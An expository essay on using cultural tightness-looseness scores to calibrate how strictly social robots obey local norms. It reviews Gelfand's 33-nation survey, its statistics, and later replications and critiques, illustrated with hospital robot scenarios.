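# Using cultural tightness-looseness to set how strictly robots follow local norms

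## What tight and loose cultures are, and how they could set a robot's strictness

Cultural tightness-looseness measures how strong a society's social norms are and how little deviation its members tolerate. Anthropologists and psychologists devised it to compare societies, and they class Singapore, for example, as tight and New Zealand as loose. A robot that works in public has to follow local norms, but its designers seldom know how much those norms matter to the people around it. They might be able to estimate this from tightness scores, which already exist for dozens of countries.

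A delivery robot is carrying medication along a hospital corridor at night when two visitors block its way. It can sound its warning tone, which breaks the norm of keeping quiet near patients' rooms, or wait for them to move and deliver the medication late. Someone must decide in advance how strictly the robot follows such norms. A stricter robot accepts a greater setback to its task in order to obey a norm, and needs less evidence before it obeys. If the manufacturer sells the same model to hospitals in Singapore and Auckland, should the Singapore robot be stricter?

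### The parts of a norm

A definition from robotics is useful here, because it takes a norm apart into pieces that a machine can store. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, a paper from Brown University, define a norm as an instruction to act, or not to act, in a certain way in a given context. They add a double condition: enough members of the community must demand of each other that they follow the instruction, and enough must in fact follow it. In symbols:

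N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

S stands for the community, in this case the staff, patients and visitors of one hospital, and C for the context, say the corridor outside the patients' rooms at night. A is the action, sounding a warning tone. D is a deontic operator, a term from the logic of duty and permission, and it shows whether people prescribe, permit or prohibit the action. The subscript f is the norm's force, or how strongly people demand that others follow it. Force ranges from "suggested" to "required" for a prescription and from "discouraged" to "forbidden" for a prohibition. In the numerical version, the scale runs from −1 for the strongest prohibition, through 0 for mere permission, to +1 for the strongest prescription. If the night staff frown on warning tones without banning them, the value might be about −0.6. P is the norm's prevalence, or how widely the community obeys it.

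A norm differs from a habit in that people demand it of each other. Many people put milk in their coffee but do not demand that others do, so Malle and colleagues count it as a widespread preference. Queueing in a coffee shop is a norm because people both do it and insist that others do it.

A robot that works from this definition needs a norm base, which is a stored set of norms for its setting. For a nurse-assistant robot, the Brown group would draw the first version from nursing manuals, interviews and survey experiments, then have people from the hospital correct it. In their examples, the robot should be quiet in a patient's room, but it should answer if the patient asks a question and announce itself if it is delivering medication. A robot that let almost nothing override "be quiet" would get both of those cases wrong, so even a strict robot needs to know which norm applies.

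### Tight and loose societies

The idea that whole societies differ in how firmly they hold to their norms goes back to the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who compared 21 traditional societies in a 1968 article. In the societies he called tight, people stated norms clearly and punished deviation severely. Loose societies had little formality or discipline and tolerated much deviant behaviour. On Pelto's scores, the Hutterites, a communal Protestant group, and the Israeli kibbutzim ranked among the tightest, and the !Kung of southern Africa and the Skolt Sámi of northern Finland among the loosest. He based the scores on institutional features such as political control, corporate ownership, theocracy and the legitimate use of force, which indicate rather little about how firmly people insist on any particular norm.

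Gelfand, Nishii and Raver (2006) gave the idea its modern form in *On the Nature and Importance of Cultural Tightness-Looseness*, extending it to modern states and the organisations inside them. They define tightness-looseness by the strength of social norms, meaning how many norms there are and how clear they are, and the strength of sanctioning, meaning how little deviance people tolerate.

Gelfand and colleagues also propose a mechanism, which they present as a list of propositions for others to test. In a tight society, parents, schools, the media and the courts permit a narrower range of behaviour and watch it more closely. People who grow up there acquire what they call felt accountability, the sense that others will evaluate their actions and may punish them. So they conform more, take fewer risks and become more alike, which in turn keeps the norms strong. Organisations adapt by adding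 rules, training staff for longer and monitoring them more closely. The supporting evidence is mostly indirect, and much of it compares Japan with the United States.

### Four things that "tight" runs together

A designer who reads that a country is tight could take the word in at least four ways:

- People there demand compliance strongly (force).
- If asked, they would report the same norms (agreement).
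- They mostly do what the norms require (prevalence).
- They come down hard on anyone who does not (punishment).

The literature does not settle which of these tightness means. In the 2006 theory, sanctioning is punishment and clarity is close to agreement, while conformity is a result of tightness. The theory does not treat force, in the Brown group's sense, as a separate element. *Tipping Points for Norm Change in Human Cultures* (2018), which models how societies switch from one norm to another, describes tight cultures as having high adherence and strict punishment. *Towards a computational model of social norms* (2018) defines tightness as the degree to which people follow norms. The questionnaire behind today's national scores averages several of these together, with items on how many norms there are, on disapproval and on compliance.

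Even careful work sometimes confuses obedience to a norm with agreement that it applies. Malle and colleagues define prevalence as how far a community obeys a norm, but in their survey they estimate it from the share of people who say the norm applies. That share measures agreement, and people can all agree on a rule that most of them break.

The difference matters once a robot has to act on single norms. Here are three from an imaginary hospital:

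| Norm | Force | Agreement | Prevalence | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the disinfection mat before entering the ward | high | high | low | low |
| Keep to the right in the corridor | low | high | high | low |
| Leave the large lift free for beds | high | low | low | high |

Everybody knows about the mat and agrees that it matters, but hurried staff walk past it and nobody comments. Nearly everyone keeps to the right, and hardly anyone would mind if a robot did not. The porters insist on the lift and shout at whoever blocks it, though most visitors and many of the nurses have never heard of the rule. (On the Brown definition it may be a norm of the porters only, which is one reason why the community belongs in the formula.)

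Each row has two highs and two lows, so averaging the four would give all three norms the same score, but the robot should treat them differently. It should stop at the mat, which it would never learn to do by copying the staff. It can leave the right-hand side of the corridor whenever that is useful. A designer who asked three people at random would probably miss the lift norm altogether, and the robot would learn of it only after breaking it and angering a porter.

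None of this refutes the theory. Gelfand and her co-authors give reasons why the four should rise and fall together across whole societies, and they may well do so. But norms like these three can still exist within any one country despite a correlation across countries, and the robot has to deal with each norm individually.

### From a tightness score to a setting on a robot

The proposal to set a robot's strictness by cultural tightness rests on three inferences. The first is that a robot should comply with norms more strictly in a tight society and tolerate more variation in a loose one. The second is that its designers can survey fewer people to learn the norms of a tight society, but need to survey more in a loose one. The third is that a country's or region's tightness score can stand in for the setting where the robot works. These inferences rely on different parts of what "tight" means,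 so one may hold while another fails.

**Complying more strictly** in a tight culture relies on the force of its norms and on punishment. High prevalence would not be enough, as the keep-right norm shows. The theory's mechanism does not carry over to robots, because a robot has no upbringing and fears no disapproval, but the reaction of bystanders could. Gelfand and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which Japanese participants responded more negatively to norm violations than Americans did, and were readier to see the violators punished. If people react to machines in the same way, a lax robot will cause more trouble in a tight society. That is a reasonable guess, but the comparison concerned violations by people.

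If it is right, a designer could put it into effect by adjusting the robot's penalties for breaking social norms. In the Brown group's scheme, the robot looks for the plan that reaches its goal with the smallest total penalty for broken norms. Efficiency is one of those norms, and in their example it has a mild force of 0.3, so being late adds a penalty of 0.3. If sounding the tone adds 0.6, the robot waits behind the two visitors. If the medication is urgent and lateness adds 0.7, it sounds the tone. For Singapore, the designer might multiply the penalties for breaking social norms by 1.5. Sounding the tone would then add 0.9, so the robot would wait even with the urgent delivery.

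Apart from the 0.3, these figures are invented, but they show that strictness has a drawback, which in this case falls on a patient. The multiplier also changes the robot's behaviour only if it isn't applied to efficiency. If everything is multiplied by 1.5, 0.6 against 0.7 becomes 0.9 against 1.05, and the robot sounds its tone as before. A tight society would therefore have to strengthen the demand for quiet more than the demand for promptness, and nothing in the theory implies that it does. Gelfand and her co-authors expect organisations in tight societies to be more efficient as well as more orderly.

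Strictness also covers how much evidence a robot needs before it follows a norm. The Brown scheme lets a robot store a norm's uncertain force as an interval, such as 0.2 to 0.8. A strict robot could act on the upper end and a tolerant one on the lower. This seems to me the more promising design, or at least the one where a mistake would do less harm, because it affects the robot's behavior only when the robot is unsure.

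A designer could ask fewer people about local norms in a tight culture if people there agree on what the norms are. If nine in ten people at a hospital report the same norm, the first person asked will probably name it, but a single answer is weak evidence if only six in ten do. The theory gives this approach some support, since it predicts that individuals in tight societies vary less in their attitudes, beliefs and behaviour. However, it doesn't predict that nurses will give the same answer about warning tones at night, because people may behave alike and still describe the rule differently.

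This inference also works against the previous one. If agreement really is higher in Singapore, a designer learns more from each answer there. But a mistake also matters more, because people there punish deviation more harshly, and a designer who fears mistakes will want to be surer of the norm before the robot starts work. In Auckland, answers vary more and a mistake matters less. Which hospital needs the larger survey depends on the size of the two effects, not on tightness alone.

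**Letting the region stand in for the setting** assumes that whichever of the four the designer needs carries over more or less intact from the society to the ward. Gelfand and colleagues do expect organisations in tight societies to have more rules and less latitude, and they cite a study that found Korean organisations more rigid and controlling than Canadian ones. But in the same article they call it an oversimplification to trace an organisation's tightness to society alone. They expect organisations that deal with great danger, such as nuclear power plants and armies, to be tight in every society, older organisations to be tighter than start-ups, and public ones to be tighter than private ones. They also expect tightness to vary within a country by region, ethnic group and domain of life.

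Hospitals handle danger daily, and many are old and public. By the theory's reasoning, then, an intensive care unit in loose New Zealand could well be tighter than a gift shop in tight Singapore. In that case, a robot that took its strictness from the national score would wrongly be stricter in the gift shop.

### What robots do with culture so far

No published robot appears to use a tightness score to set how strictly it follows norms. The proposal is an untested inference from social science. Two papers on machines use tightness for other purposes, and neither establishes how strictly a machine should follow a norm. *Towards a computational model of social norms* uses it to predict whether a person will follow a norm. *Impact of cultural tightness on consumers' preference for anthropomorphic AI services* reports that, across more than 12,000 product reviews and four experiments, tightness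 lowered customers' preference for human-like AI services, apparently because it raised anxiety about social interaction.

The nearest precedent bases a robot's behaviour on a different national score, individualism, which is the degree to which a country's people look after themselves rather than rely on a group. In *A framework for Culture-aware Robots based on Fuzzy Logic*, Bruno, Mastrogiovanni and colleagues (2017) used this score to set the distance at which a robot stops to talk. They sorted the scores of 110 countries into two overlapping clusters and wrote a rule for each, so that the robot stands close for the less individualist cluster and far for the more individualist one. Fuzzy logic, which lets a country belong partly to each cluster, turned the rules into a smooth curve. The curve gives 69.9 cm for an average Arab score of 38 and 100.7 cm for Germany's score of 67.

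In an earlier experiment, Arab participants had placed a robot about 65 cm away and Germans about 85 cm. The framework correctly predicts that Germans keep the robot farther away, but it overestimates their distance by about 15 cm. Bruno and colleagues tested it only in software and asked for larger trials. A designer also can't simply replace individualism with tightness, because individualist countries can be tight or loose. Gelfand and her co-authors class both Germany and the United States as individualist, but only Germany as tight.

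That framework belongs to CARESSES, a European and Japanese project on care robots for the elderly. *The CARESSES EU-Japan project* (2017) likewise proposes using national scores to encode culture from the top down, but warns that a nation can have a cultural identity without being uniform. Nine years later, the greeting robot that Hussain, Bhura and colleagues (2026) describe in *S.E.A.G.R* still relies on nationality. It reads a visitor's badge, looks up the nationality the visitor registered, and bows to a Japanese guest or offers an Indian guest a namaste. If it finds no match, it nods and keeps its distance. Its designers have run no user study, and they concede that it assigns greetings by nationality without asking people how they would like a robot to greet them. In later versions, they want visitors to state a preference when they register.

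## The 33-nation study behind the national scores

The national tightness scores come from a single survey. Gelfand and more than forty co-authors surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations between 2000 and 2003, about 200 per nation, and reported the results in *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (2011). Roughly half were university students who took part for course credit. The rest were adults whom the researchers approached in public waiting areas or found in adult-education classes. The average age was 30, 59% were women, and nearly three in four called themselves middle class. The study counts the former East and West Germany as two nations, and does the same with Hong Kong and mainland China.

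### Six statements about a country

Each respondent rated six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). In paraphrase:

- This country has many social norms that people ought to follow.
- It is very clear how one should act in most situations.
- People mostly agree about which behaviour is appropriate.
- People are largely free to choose how they behave. (Agreement counts towards looseness.)
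- Anyone who behaves inappropriately meets strong disapproval.
- Nearly everyone obeys the norms.

The statement about obedience concerns prevalence, the one about disapproval concerns punishment, and the one about appropriate behaviour concerns agreement. None deals directly with force, although disapproval comes close. All six statements refer to the country as a whole. If a Singaporean strongly agrees that people in Singapore share a view of appropriate behaviour, that is an opinion about Singaporeans, which is weaker evidence than finding that they share one.

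The statement about freedom fits badly with the others. Its loading, a measure of how closely an item follows what all six share, was 0.26, while each of the other five reached at least 0.68. Mandel and Realo, in *Across-Time Change and Variation in Cultural Tightness-Looseness* (2015), found the same problem in two large Estonian surveys. Estonians who agreed that their country had many clear norms also tended to agree that people there were free to behave as they liked, so Mandel and Realo dropped the item. Both answers may be accurate, because a country can have strict rules for funerals and still let people behave as they like in a park.

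People in some countries tend to tick high numbers whatever the question, so Gelfand and her co-authors calculated the scores by subtracting each person's average answer over the whole survey from their ratings of the six statements, then multiplying the result by ten. The American score of 5.1 therefore means Americans rated the six statements about half a point above their own average answer. Scores run from 1.6 for Ukraine to 12.3 for Pakistan, a range of about 1.1 points on the six-point scale.

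Estonia is the second loosest of the 33 nations, but its uncorrected average was 3.86, close to "slightly agree". A low score therefore does not mean that people think their country has few norms.

### Where the respondents lived

| Nation | Where the researchers collected the answers | People | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Odessa | 184 | 1.6 |
| Estonia | Tartu | 188 | 2.6 |
| New Zealand | Wellington | 208 | 3.9 |
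| United States | Washington DC, Maryland, Virginia | 199 | 5.1 |
| Japan | Tokyo, Osaka | 246 | 8.6 |
| Norway | Bergen | 252 | 9.5 |
| Singapore | Singapore | 212 | 10.4 |
| Pakistan | Hyderabad | 190 | 12.3 |

The American figure thus comes from one part of the east coast. Norway scores higher than Japan, but all its respondents were in Bergen, so the data don't show whether the whole country is tight or only that city. The French score rests on 111 people in Paris and nearby Cergy, who answered in English because they belonged to English-speaking institutions. A manufacturer using the New Zealand score for a customer in Auckland would be relying on the opinions of people in Wellington.

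Gelfand and her co-authors acknowledge that the samples do not represent their nations. They trust the scores anyway, partly because different groups of respondents rank the nations in much the same order. Students' scores correlate at 0.83 with those of working adults, and women's scores at 0.84 with men's. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) This is good evidence that the mix of students and workers matters little, but weaker evidence that the choice of cities matters little, because the students and workers in each nation mostly came from the same few cities.

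The researchers also compared the scores with outside data. The scores correlate at 0.61 with tightness ratings that Harry Triandis, a leading cultural psychologist, had given nations. In the World Values Survey, which uses representative samples, people in tighter nations found acts such as dodging fares, taking bribes and divorcing less justifiable (a correlation of −0.48). Public clocks were more accurate in tighter nations, and fewer people there said they wrote with the left hand, though the handedness figures cover only 11 nations.

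The best check on the sampling comes from Estonia. Mandel and Realo analysed the answers of a nationally representative sample of 1,582 people who had completed the questionnaire in 2002. Their average was 3.86, the same as for the 188 people in Tartu, of whom 87% were women and half were students. Estonian and Russian speakers had almost identical averages. By 2012 the national average had risen only to 4.02, even though Estonia had joined the EU and gone through a financial crisis in the meantime. A small convenience sample can therefore match the national average, at least in a country of 1.3 million people, although some later retests of the scale elsewhere have gone less well. Mandel and Realo expect larger and more divided countries to vary more.

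### What 0.85, 0.13 and 0.97 mean

Averaging a nation's answers makes sense only if people there give broadly similar ones. Gelfand and her co-authors checked this with an index of within-group agreement, which is 1 if everyone answers alike and 0 if the answers are as spread out as random ones. The index averaged 0.85 across the 33 nations.

That sounds like near-consensus, but the index rises with the number of statements. If *a* is the agreement on a single statement, the agreement on J statements is

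r = J·a / (J·a + 1 − a)

With six statements, an r of 0.85 corresponds to an *a* of about 0.49, which means the variance of the answers to any one statement was about half of what random answers would give. The standard deviation, the typical distance of an answer from the average, was therefore about 1.2 points. Mandel and Realo found almost exactly the same spread in Estonia in 2002. In a typical nation, some people slightly disagree that the norms are clear while others moderately agree.

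The index also does not measure whether people report the same norms. Two nurses may both think Singapore is tight and still give different rules for the corridor at night.

A designer can ask fewer people in a tight society only if agreement increases with tightness. Gelfand and her co-authors do not relate the agreement index to the tightness scores. Their closest evidence is a correlation of −0.56 between tightness and the spread of answers in the World Values Survey, which means that people in tighter nations tend to differ less over whether bribery or divorce is justifiable. Some of this correlation may be an artefact, because the spread is automatically small when most people choose "never justifiable", the end of the scale. Opinions about divorce are also very different from rules about warning tones.

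The intraclass correlation, ICC(1), was 0.13, meaning that 13% of the variance in individual scores lies between nations. The other 87% comes from differences between people in the same nation and noise in each person's answers.

How can the national averages be reliable when nation explains so little? The reason is that personal differences largely cancel out in an average, whereas the difference between nations stays. If one respondent in Bergen exaggerates how strict Norwegians are, another probably plays it down, and with 200 respondents little of this remains. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over n people:

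reliability = n × ICC(1) / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC(1))

For 200 people the formula gives 26 / 26.9, or 0.97, which Gelfand and her co-authors report as ICC(2). At that value, 97% of the variance among the national averages reflects real differences between the populations sampled, and 3% comes from chance in who filled in the form. The formula gives 2.6 / 3.47, or 0.75, for 20 people, 1.3 / 2.17, or 0.60, for 10 people, and 0.13 for one person.

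These figures show what would happen if the researchers drew new respondents in the same way. The 0.97 means that another 252 people in Bergen would give about the same score, but it is not evidence about people in Tromsø. The figures also concern only the ranking of nations. Twenty respondents place a country fairly well among the 33, but this does not show whether 20 nurses would be enough, or too many, to learn the norms of one ward.

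Nation accounts for only 13% of the variance in individual scores, so a national score is a weak guide to what one person will think. The 33 national scores have a standard deviation of about 2.8, which, given the 13%, means individual scores within a nation must have a standard deviation of about 7. Singapore and New Zealand are only 6.5 points apart. If scores in both countries follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen New Zealander will rate New Zealand as tighter than a randomly chosen Singaporean rates Singapore about one time in four. With the same assumption, an American would rate the United States as tighter than a Japanese person rates Japan more than one time in three.

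### Why some nations are tighter

Gelfand and her co-authors attribute the differences between nations to the threats they have faced. People who live crowded together, or whose country suffers floods, invasions or epidemics, need to coordinate to survive. Strong norms help them do so, and people punish deviation because it endangers everyone. Where threats are rare, people can tolerate more deviation.

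The correlations mostly fit this account. After adjustment for national wealth, tightness correlates at 0.47 with vulnerability to natural disasters, at 0.41 with territorial threats from neighbours between 1918 and 2001, and at 0.36 with the historical prevalence of disease. The correlation with population density in the year 1500 is higher, at 0.77, but only 11 nations had data for that year. For density in 2000, with data from 32 nations, the correlation is 0.31, which could be due to chance. Tightness shows no correlation with the share of arable land.

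Correlations over so few cases are imprecise. With 30 nations, an observed correlation of 0.47 is compatible with a true correlation between about 0.1 and 0.7. The usual calculation also treats each nation as an independent case. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) point out that neighbouring nations and nations with a common cultural ancestry are not independent, and that ignoring this produces too many false positives. East and West Germany, for example, are counted separately among the 33, though they shared most of their history until 1945.

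The researchers tested nearly fifty national indicators, including death penalty laws, press freedom and church attendance, and most correlated with tightness in the predicted direction. Chance alone is unlikely to produce that result, although many of the indicators overlap (infant mortality and under-five mortality, for instance, are nearly the same thing). The correlations can't establish the direction of cause, which Gelfand and her co-authors think probably runs both ways. In *Tight and Loose Cultures*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, Gelfand adds that diversity, debate and mobility also matter, and that some tight cultures have faced little threat while some loose ones have faced a good deal.

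A robot's designer can use the scores without accepting the explanation. The explanation is useful to the designer as evidence that the six statements measure something real about nations, and even a moderately convincing pattern provides some of that evidence.

### Twelve behaviours in fifteen settings

A second measure in the same survey is closer to what a robot needs. Respondents rated how appropriate each of 12 behaviours would be in each of 15 settings (180 combinations), from 1 (extremely inappropriate) to 6 (extremely appropriate). The behaviours included talking, eating, arguing, singing, crying, flirting and listening to music. The settings included a library, a doctor's office, a workplace, a restaurant, a lift and a funeral.

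The American psychologists Price and Bouffard devised the method in 1974. To adapt it for other cultures, Gelfand's team collected diaries of everyday activities and had focus groups in each nation discard whatever they found untranslatable or ambiguous. The team also kept only behaviours that are physically possible in any setting, which excluded running because people can't run on a bus. A later survey of 90 societies drew on the same behaviours and settings.

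A setting's average rating over the 12 behaviours shows how much it permits, and reversing that average gives its situational constraint. Averaging constraint over all 15 settings gives a figure for the nation. In the American data, the job interview was the most constrained setting, followed by the funeral, the classroom and the library. The bedroom was the least constrained and the public park the second least. For the eight settings that Price and Bouffard had also used three decades earlier, the new ratings correlated with theirs at 0.92.

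Nationality explains more of the variation in these ratings than in answers to the six statements. The ICC(1) is 0.31, so by the Spearman-Brown formula ten respondents would give a reliability of 0.82, compared with 0.60 for the six statements. Part of the improvement comes from averaging 180 ratings instead of six, which reduces noise. For single settings, ICC(1) ranges from 0.09 to 0.36, so nationality explains about four times as much of the variation in some settings as in others.

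People also agree more about concrete behaviour than about their country in general. Within single settings, the index of agreement over the 12 behaviours averages about 0.95. By the formula above, this is equivalent to roughly 0.6 for a single behaviour, compared with 0.49 for a single statement about the country. Some of these judgements are easy for most people in any country, such as whether flirting is appropriate at a funeral.

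Tightness scores and situational constraint correlate at 0.55 across the nations, so people in tighter nations tend to judge fewer everyday behaviours appropriate. The two measures share about 30% of their variance (0.55 squared), and the other 70% of the variation in constraint is unrelated to the tightness score. One sentence in the printed article attributes higher constraint to loose nations. This must be a slip, because the correlation is positive and, according to a note to the article, high values mean high constraint. Gelfand (2012) states the relation correctly in the review *Culture's Constraints*.

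The way the researchers corrected the answers may explain part of the correlation. They subtracted each person's average over the whole survey, including the 180 ratings. Someone who finds most behaviour inappropriate has a low average, so their answers to the six statements come out higher after the correction. This could create a correlation between the two measures even if culture did not link them. But Gelfand and her co-authors report that uncorrected answers gave much the same results, so the effect is probably small.

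They also found that people in more constrained nations describe themselves as more cautious, dutiful and self-controlled. The pattern held when the ratings of behaviour came from half the respondents in each nation and the self-descriptions came from the other half. This finding is consistent with the 2006 theory's idea of felt accountability.

### One nation, many settings

Based on the scores, the manufacturer with customers in Singapore and New Zealand can expect Singaporeans, on average, to describe their country as having clearer norms, more compliance and stronger disapproval of violations than New Zealanders describe in theirs. Singaporeans will probably also regard fewer everyday behaviours as appropriate. The study's 15 settings did not include a hospital ward, and a national score can mislead even for the settings it did include.

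Realo, Linnamägi and Gelfand (2015), in *The cultural dimension of tightness–looseness*, took the Estonian and Greek answers apart setting by setting, with three more behaviours than the 33-nation analysis had used. Greece has a tightness score of 3.9 and Estonia one of 2.6, a gap so small that samples of this size can barely establish it. Here are some of the average ratings, where a lower number means that people judge less behaviour appropriate:

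| Setting | Estonia | Greece | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job interview | 2.30 | 1.85 | 0.45 |
| Library | 3.42 | 2.43 | 0.99 |
| Workplace | 3.75 | 2.81 | 0.94 |
| Doctor's office | 2.86 | 2.75 | 0.11 |
| City pavement | 4.12 | 4.07 | 0.05 |
| Own bedroom | 5.54 | 5.23 | 0.31 |
| All 15 settings | 3.66 | 3.22 | 0.44 |

Greeks are much stricter than Estonians about libraries and workplaces, but barely stricter about the doctor's office or the pavement. The two countries also rank the settings differently, since the library is more constrained than the doctor's office in Greece but less constrained in Estonia. If a designer made a robot uniformly stricter for Greece, the change would be roughly right in the library but would gain nothing at the doctor's office.

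The differences between settings are also far larger than the difference between the countries. The Estonian average is more than three points higher for the bedroom than for the job interview, while the two national averages are less than half a point apart. Estonia and Greece are both fairly loose, so this is a weak test, and Ukraine and Pakistan might well differ more. But the two countries rank the 15 settings very similarly (a rank correlation of 0.90), which suggests that a designer would learn more from the type of place than from which of the two countries it was in.

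An average across the behaviours in a setting can hide differences between countries on a single behaviour. Estonians consider singing at a funeral highly appropriate, while Greeks consider it one of the least appropriate things to do there. The two groups hardly differ on crying, which both accept, or on reading a newspaper.

A few months before the survey, Realo and colleagues also sent observers to eight public settings in Tallinn and Athens to count what people did in 20-minute sessions. In both countries, people more often did what survey respondents later called appropriate. The pattern of behaviour differed significantly between the cities in only two of the eight settings, one of which was the funeral. With at most two sessions per setting, the observers could easily have missed smaller differences. Still, people in the two capitals seem to have behaved more alike than the questionnaires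 suggested, and a robot that learned how to behave by watching them would have had little reason to be stricter in Athens.

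## Retests of the tightness scale

Giving a country a single tightness score assumes that the six statements measure one thing and that people in the country answer them in much the same way. Treviño, Egri and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-country, multi-sector replication challenge*, tested both assumptions and found that neither held. They gave the questionnaire to 18 groups, made up of business professionals, schoolteachers and college students in each of six countries (China, Mexico, the Netherlands, Russia, Spain and the United States).

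### Whether the six statements belong together

If tightness is a single dimension, a person's answers to all six statements should reflect one underlying opinion about the country. A statistical model can then predict how strongly each pair of answers correlates. Treviño and colleagues compared these predictions with the answers from their 18 groups, and the data did not support the one-dimensional model. They also tried a method that assumes no particular number of dimensions, and again the statements did not form a single dimension across cultures.

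The statement about freedom, which Mandel and Realo had to drop in Estonia, causes some of the scale's problems and performed even worse in China. *Validation of the Chinese Cultural Tightness–Looseness Scale*, from Renmin University, tested the questionnaire on several thousand people with an average age of about 22. Agreeing that people are free to choose how they behave should lower the tightness score, but the quarter or so of respondents with the highest scores agreed with it more (about 5.5 out of 6) than those with the lowest (about 4.4). *Validation of the Chinese Cultural Tightness–Looseness Scale and General Tightness–Looseness Scale* (2023) suggests that people in China may feel both constrained by norms and increasingly free. After the researchers removed this statement and the one about the number of norms, the remaining four formed a single dimension.

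In Estonia, dropping the statement about freedom only partly fixed the scale. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer a set of related statements, should by convention reach about 0.7. For all six statements it was 0.47 in 2002 and 0.51 in 2012, and without the freedom statement it rose to 0.61 and 0.71. Even then, the one-dimensional model fit only when Mandel and Realo let two pairs of statements correlate beyond what general tightness explained. One pair covered the number of norms and their clarity, and the other covered disapproval and obedience.

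The Renmin researchers also tested a longer questionnaire about how tight people find their own lives. Its statements split into two dimensions, norm compliance and social sanctions, and a one-dimension model fitted badly. A robot's designer needs this distinction, because a single total would hide the difference between staff who walk past the disinfection mat without comment and porters who shout at whoever blocks the large lift.

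Some retests have gone badly, but *People's political views, perceived social norms, and individualism shape their privacy concerns* reports one clear dimension among 4,260 people in Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, the United States, the United Kingdom and New Zealand. That dimension accounts for about 39% of the variation in answers to the six questions, compared with 62% in the 33-nation study.

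Another defence of the scale is that Gelfand and her co-authors wanted to compare nations, and they reported a reliability of 0.85 for national averages. Ratings of two statements can be correlated across nations without being correlated among people in one nation. Norwegians might rate both disapproval and obedience higher than Ukrainians do, even if the Norwegians who notice the most disapproval are not the ones who notice the most obedience. A poor fit within 18 groups therefore doesn't rule out a single dimension between countries. But Gelfand and her co-authors also claimed in 2011 to have found the same structure within each nation, and Treviño and colleagues' results contradict that.

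### Whether a country has one answer

Treviño and colleagues also found too little agreement among respondents to justify averaging their answers into a country score. The agreement index in the 33-nation study was 0.85, well above the 0.7 that researchers commonly require, but this index is appropriate only if the six statements measure the same thing. If they do not, the agreement on a single statement, about 0.49, is more relevant.

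The six countries also ranked in a substantially different order than in 2011, both overall and within the separate groups. With only six countries, small differences can change the order. Still, the 2011 study cited the similar rankings by students and working adults as evidence that its choice of respondents mattered little, and a manufacturer who relies on the scores needs that to be true.

A later survey by Eriksson and colleagues, including Gelfand, produced new scores for 57 countries from 22,863 people. Most were students, but the researchers added non-student samples in 31 countries and compared students from different cities in ten countries. These are the right kind of checks, though participants still answered questions about their country rather than their school or office.

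Individual scores are also noisy. When 162 of the Chinese respondents completed the shortened questionnaire again four weeks later, their two scores correlated at only 0.47, though China can hardly have changed much in a month. Averaging over hundreds of people removes most of this noise, but much of it will remain if a designer asks only three members of staff how tight their country is.

### Ten years in Estonia

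The Estonian surveys are the best evidence on how quickly a score goes out of date. Between 2002 and 2012 the average score rose by 0.16 points. That is small compared with the spread of individual scores, most of which lay within about three quarters of a point of the average, and the survey year explains only 1% of the variation in them. Both surveys drew random samples of the population, so a change in the kind of respondent is unlikely to have caused the rise.

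Some groups differed in 2002, but the differences had gone ten years later:

| Group | 2002 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 3.80 | 4.02 |
| Women | 3.91 | 4.01 |
| Primary education | 3.95 | 4.05 |
| Higher education | 3.77 | 4.02 |
| City | 3.83 | 4.00 |
| Village or farm | 3.90 | 4.05 |

In 2002, women rated Estonia as slightly tighter than men did, and people with less education rated it as tighter than graduates did. The gap between the least and most educated was 0.18, slightly more than Estonia's overall change over the decade. Urban and rural residents did not differ significantly in either year. Mandel and Realo had expected more variety in a loose country. The similarity between groups is evidence against Treviño and colleagues' doubts about national averages, at least in a small country. However, only the averages of large groups were similar, and individual Estonians still disagreed.

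Estonians in 2012 reported about as many norms as before and about as much disapproval of bad behaviour. But they found the norms somewhat clearer and saw more agreement about them, and the rating for obedience rose from 3.29 to 3.70. Mandel and Realo think norms had probably settled after the upheaval of independence in 1991, though they cannot confirm it. Based on these answers, a designer would have made a robot stricter if its strictness depended on how widely people obey norms, but would have had no reason to change it if its strictness depended on how harshly people react to violations.

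Two groups can also have similar scores but different norms. Estonian and Russian speakers gave their country nearly identical ratings in both years, but Mandel and Realo point out that the questionnaire measures how strong people think norms are, and the two groups may follow different ones. A robot in a Russian-speaking clinic in Narva could therefore be set to the right strictness but follow the wrong norms.

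### A country's norms or its reputation

Few people have lived in enough countries to judge how strict their own is, so they may rely on its reputation. Singaporeans, for example, may call Singapore strict partly because it has a reputation for strictness. Minkov, Akaliyski and colleagues (2025) argue in *The nature and utility of cultural tightness–looseness* that tightness scores probably reflect unfounded national self-stereotypes of this kind. Using the data from Eriksson and colleagues, they compared people's opinions of their compatriots with what people reported about themselves. For some statements, the two were uncorrelated across countries.

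Minkov and colleagues also found that the main supposed causes of tightness did not predict the scores, and that the scores had little or no effect on its supposed consequences. One of these consequences was how often people said that others react to inappropriate behaviour, which is close to what a designer would hope to learn from a tightness score. They add that people in different societies have different ideas in mind when they answer the scale's questions. They propose treating much of tightness as part of individualism-collectivism, and stress that a society can be tight in one domain of life and loose in another.

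A partly different diagnosis comes from a preprint, *Strict norms and perceived cultural tightness have distinct societal consequences*, which separates two things that the theory combines. Perceived tightness is what the six statements measure. Norm strictness is how far people restrict behaviour. The two correlate at only 0.10 across 83 societies. These are some of the scores:

| Society | Perceived tightness | Norm strictness |
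|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4.66 | −0.05 |
| Japan | 4.35 | 0.51 |
| Finland | 4.03 | −0.44 |
| New Zealand | 4.01 | −0.08 |
| United States | 3.94 | 0.16 |
| Pakistan | 3.90 | 0.61 |

Singapore has the highest perceived tightness of all 83, yet its norm strictness is almost the same as New Zealand's, on a scale that runs from −0.44 to 1.03. If these figures are right, the manufacturer with hospitals in both countries has much less reason to make the Singapore robot stricter than the tightness scores suggest. Pakistan, the tightest nation in 2011, now falls just below the United States on perceived tightness, although it remains well above it on strictness. (The 2011 scores were corrected for people's habit of ticking high or low numbers, so the two rankings are not strictly comparable.)

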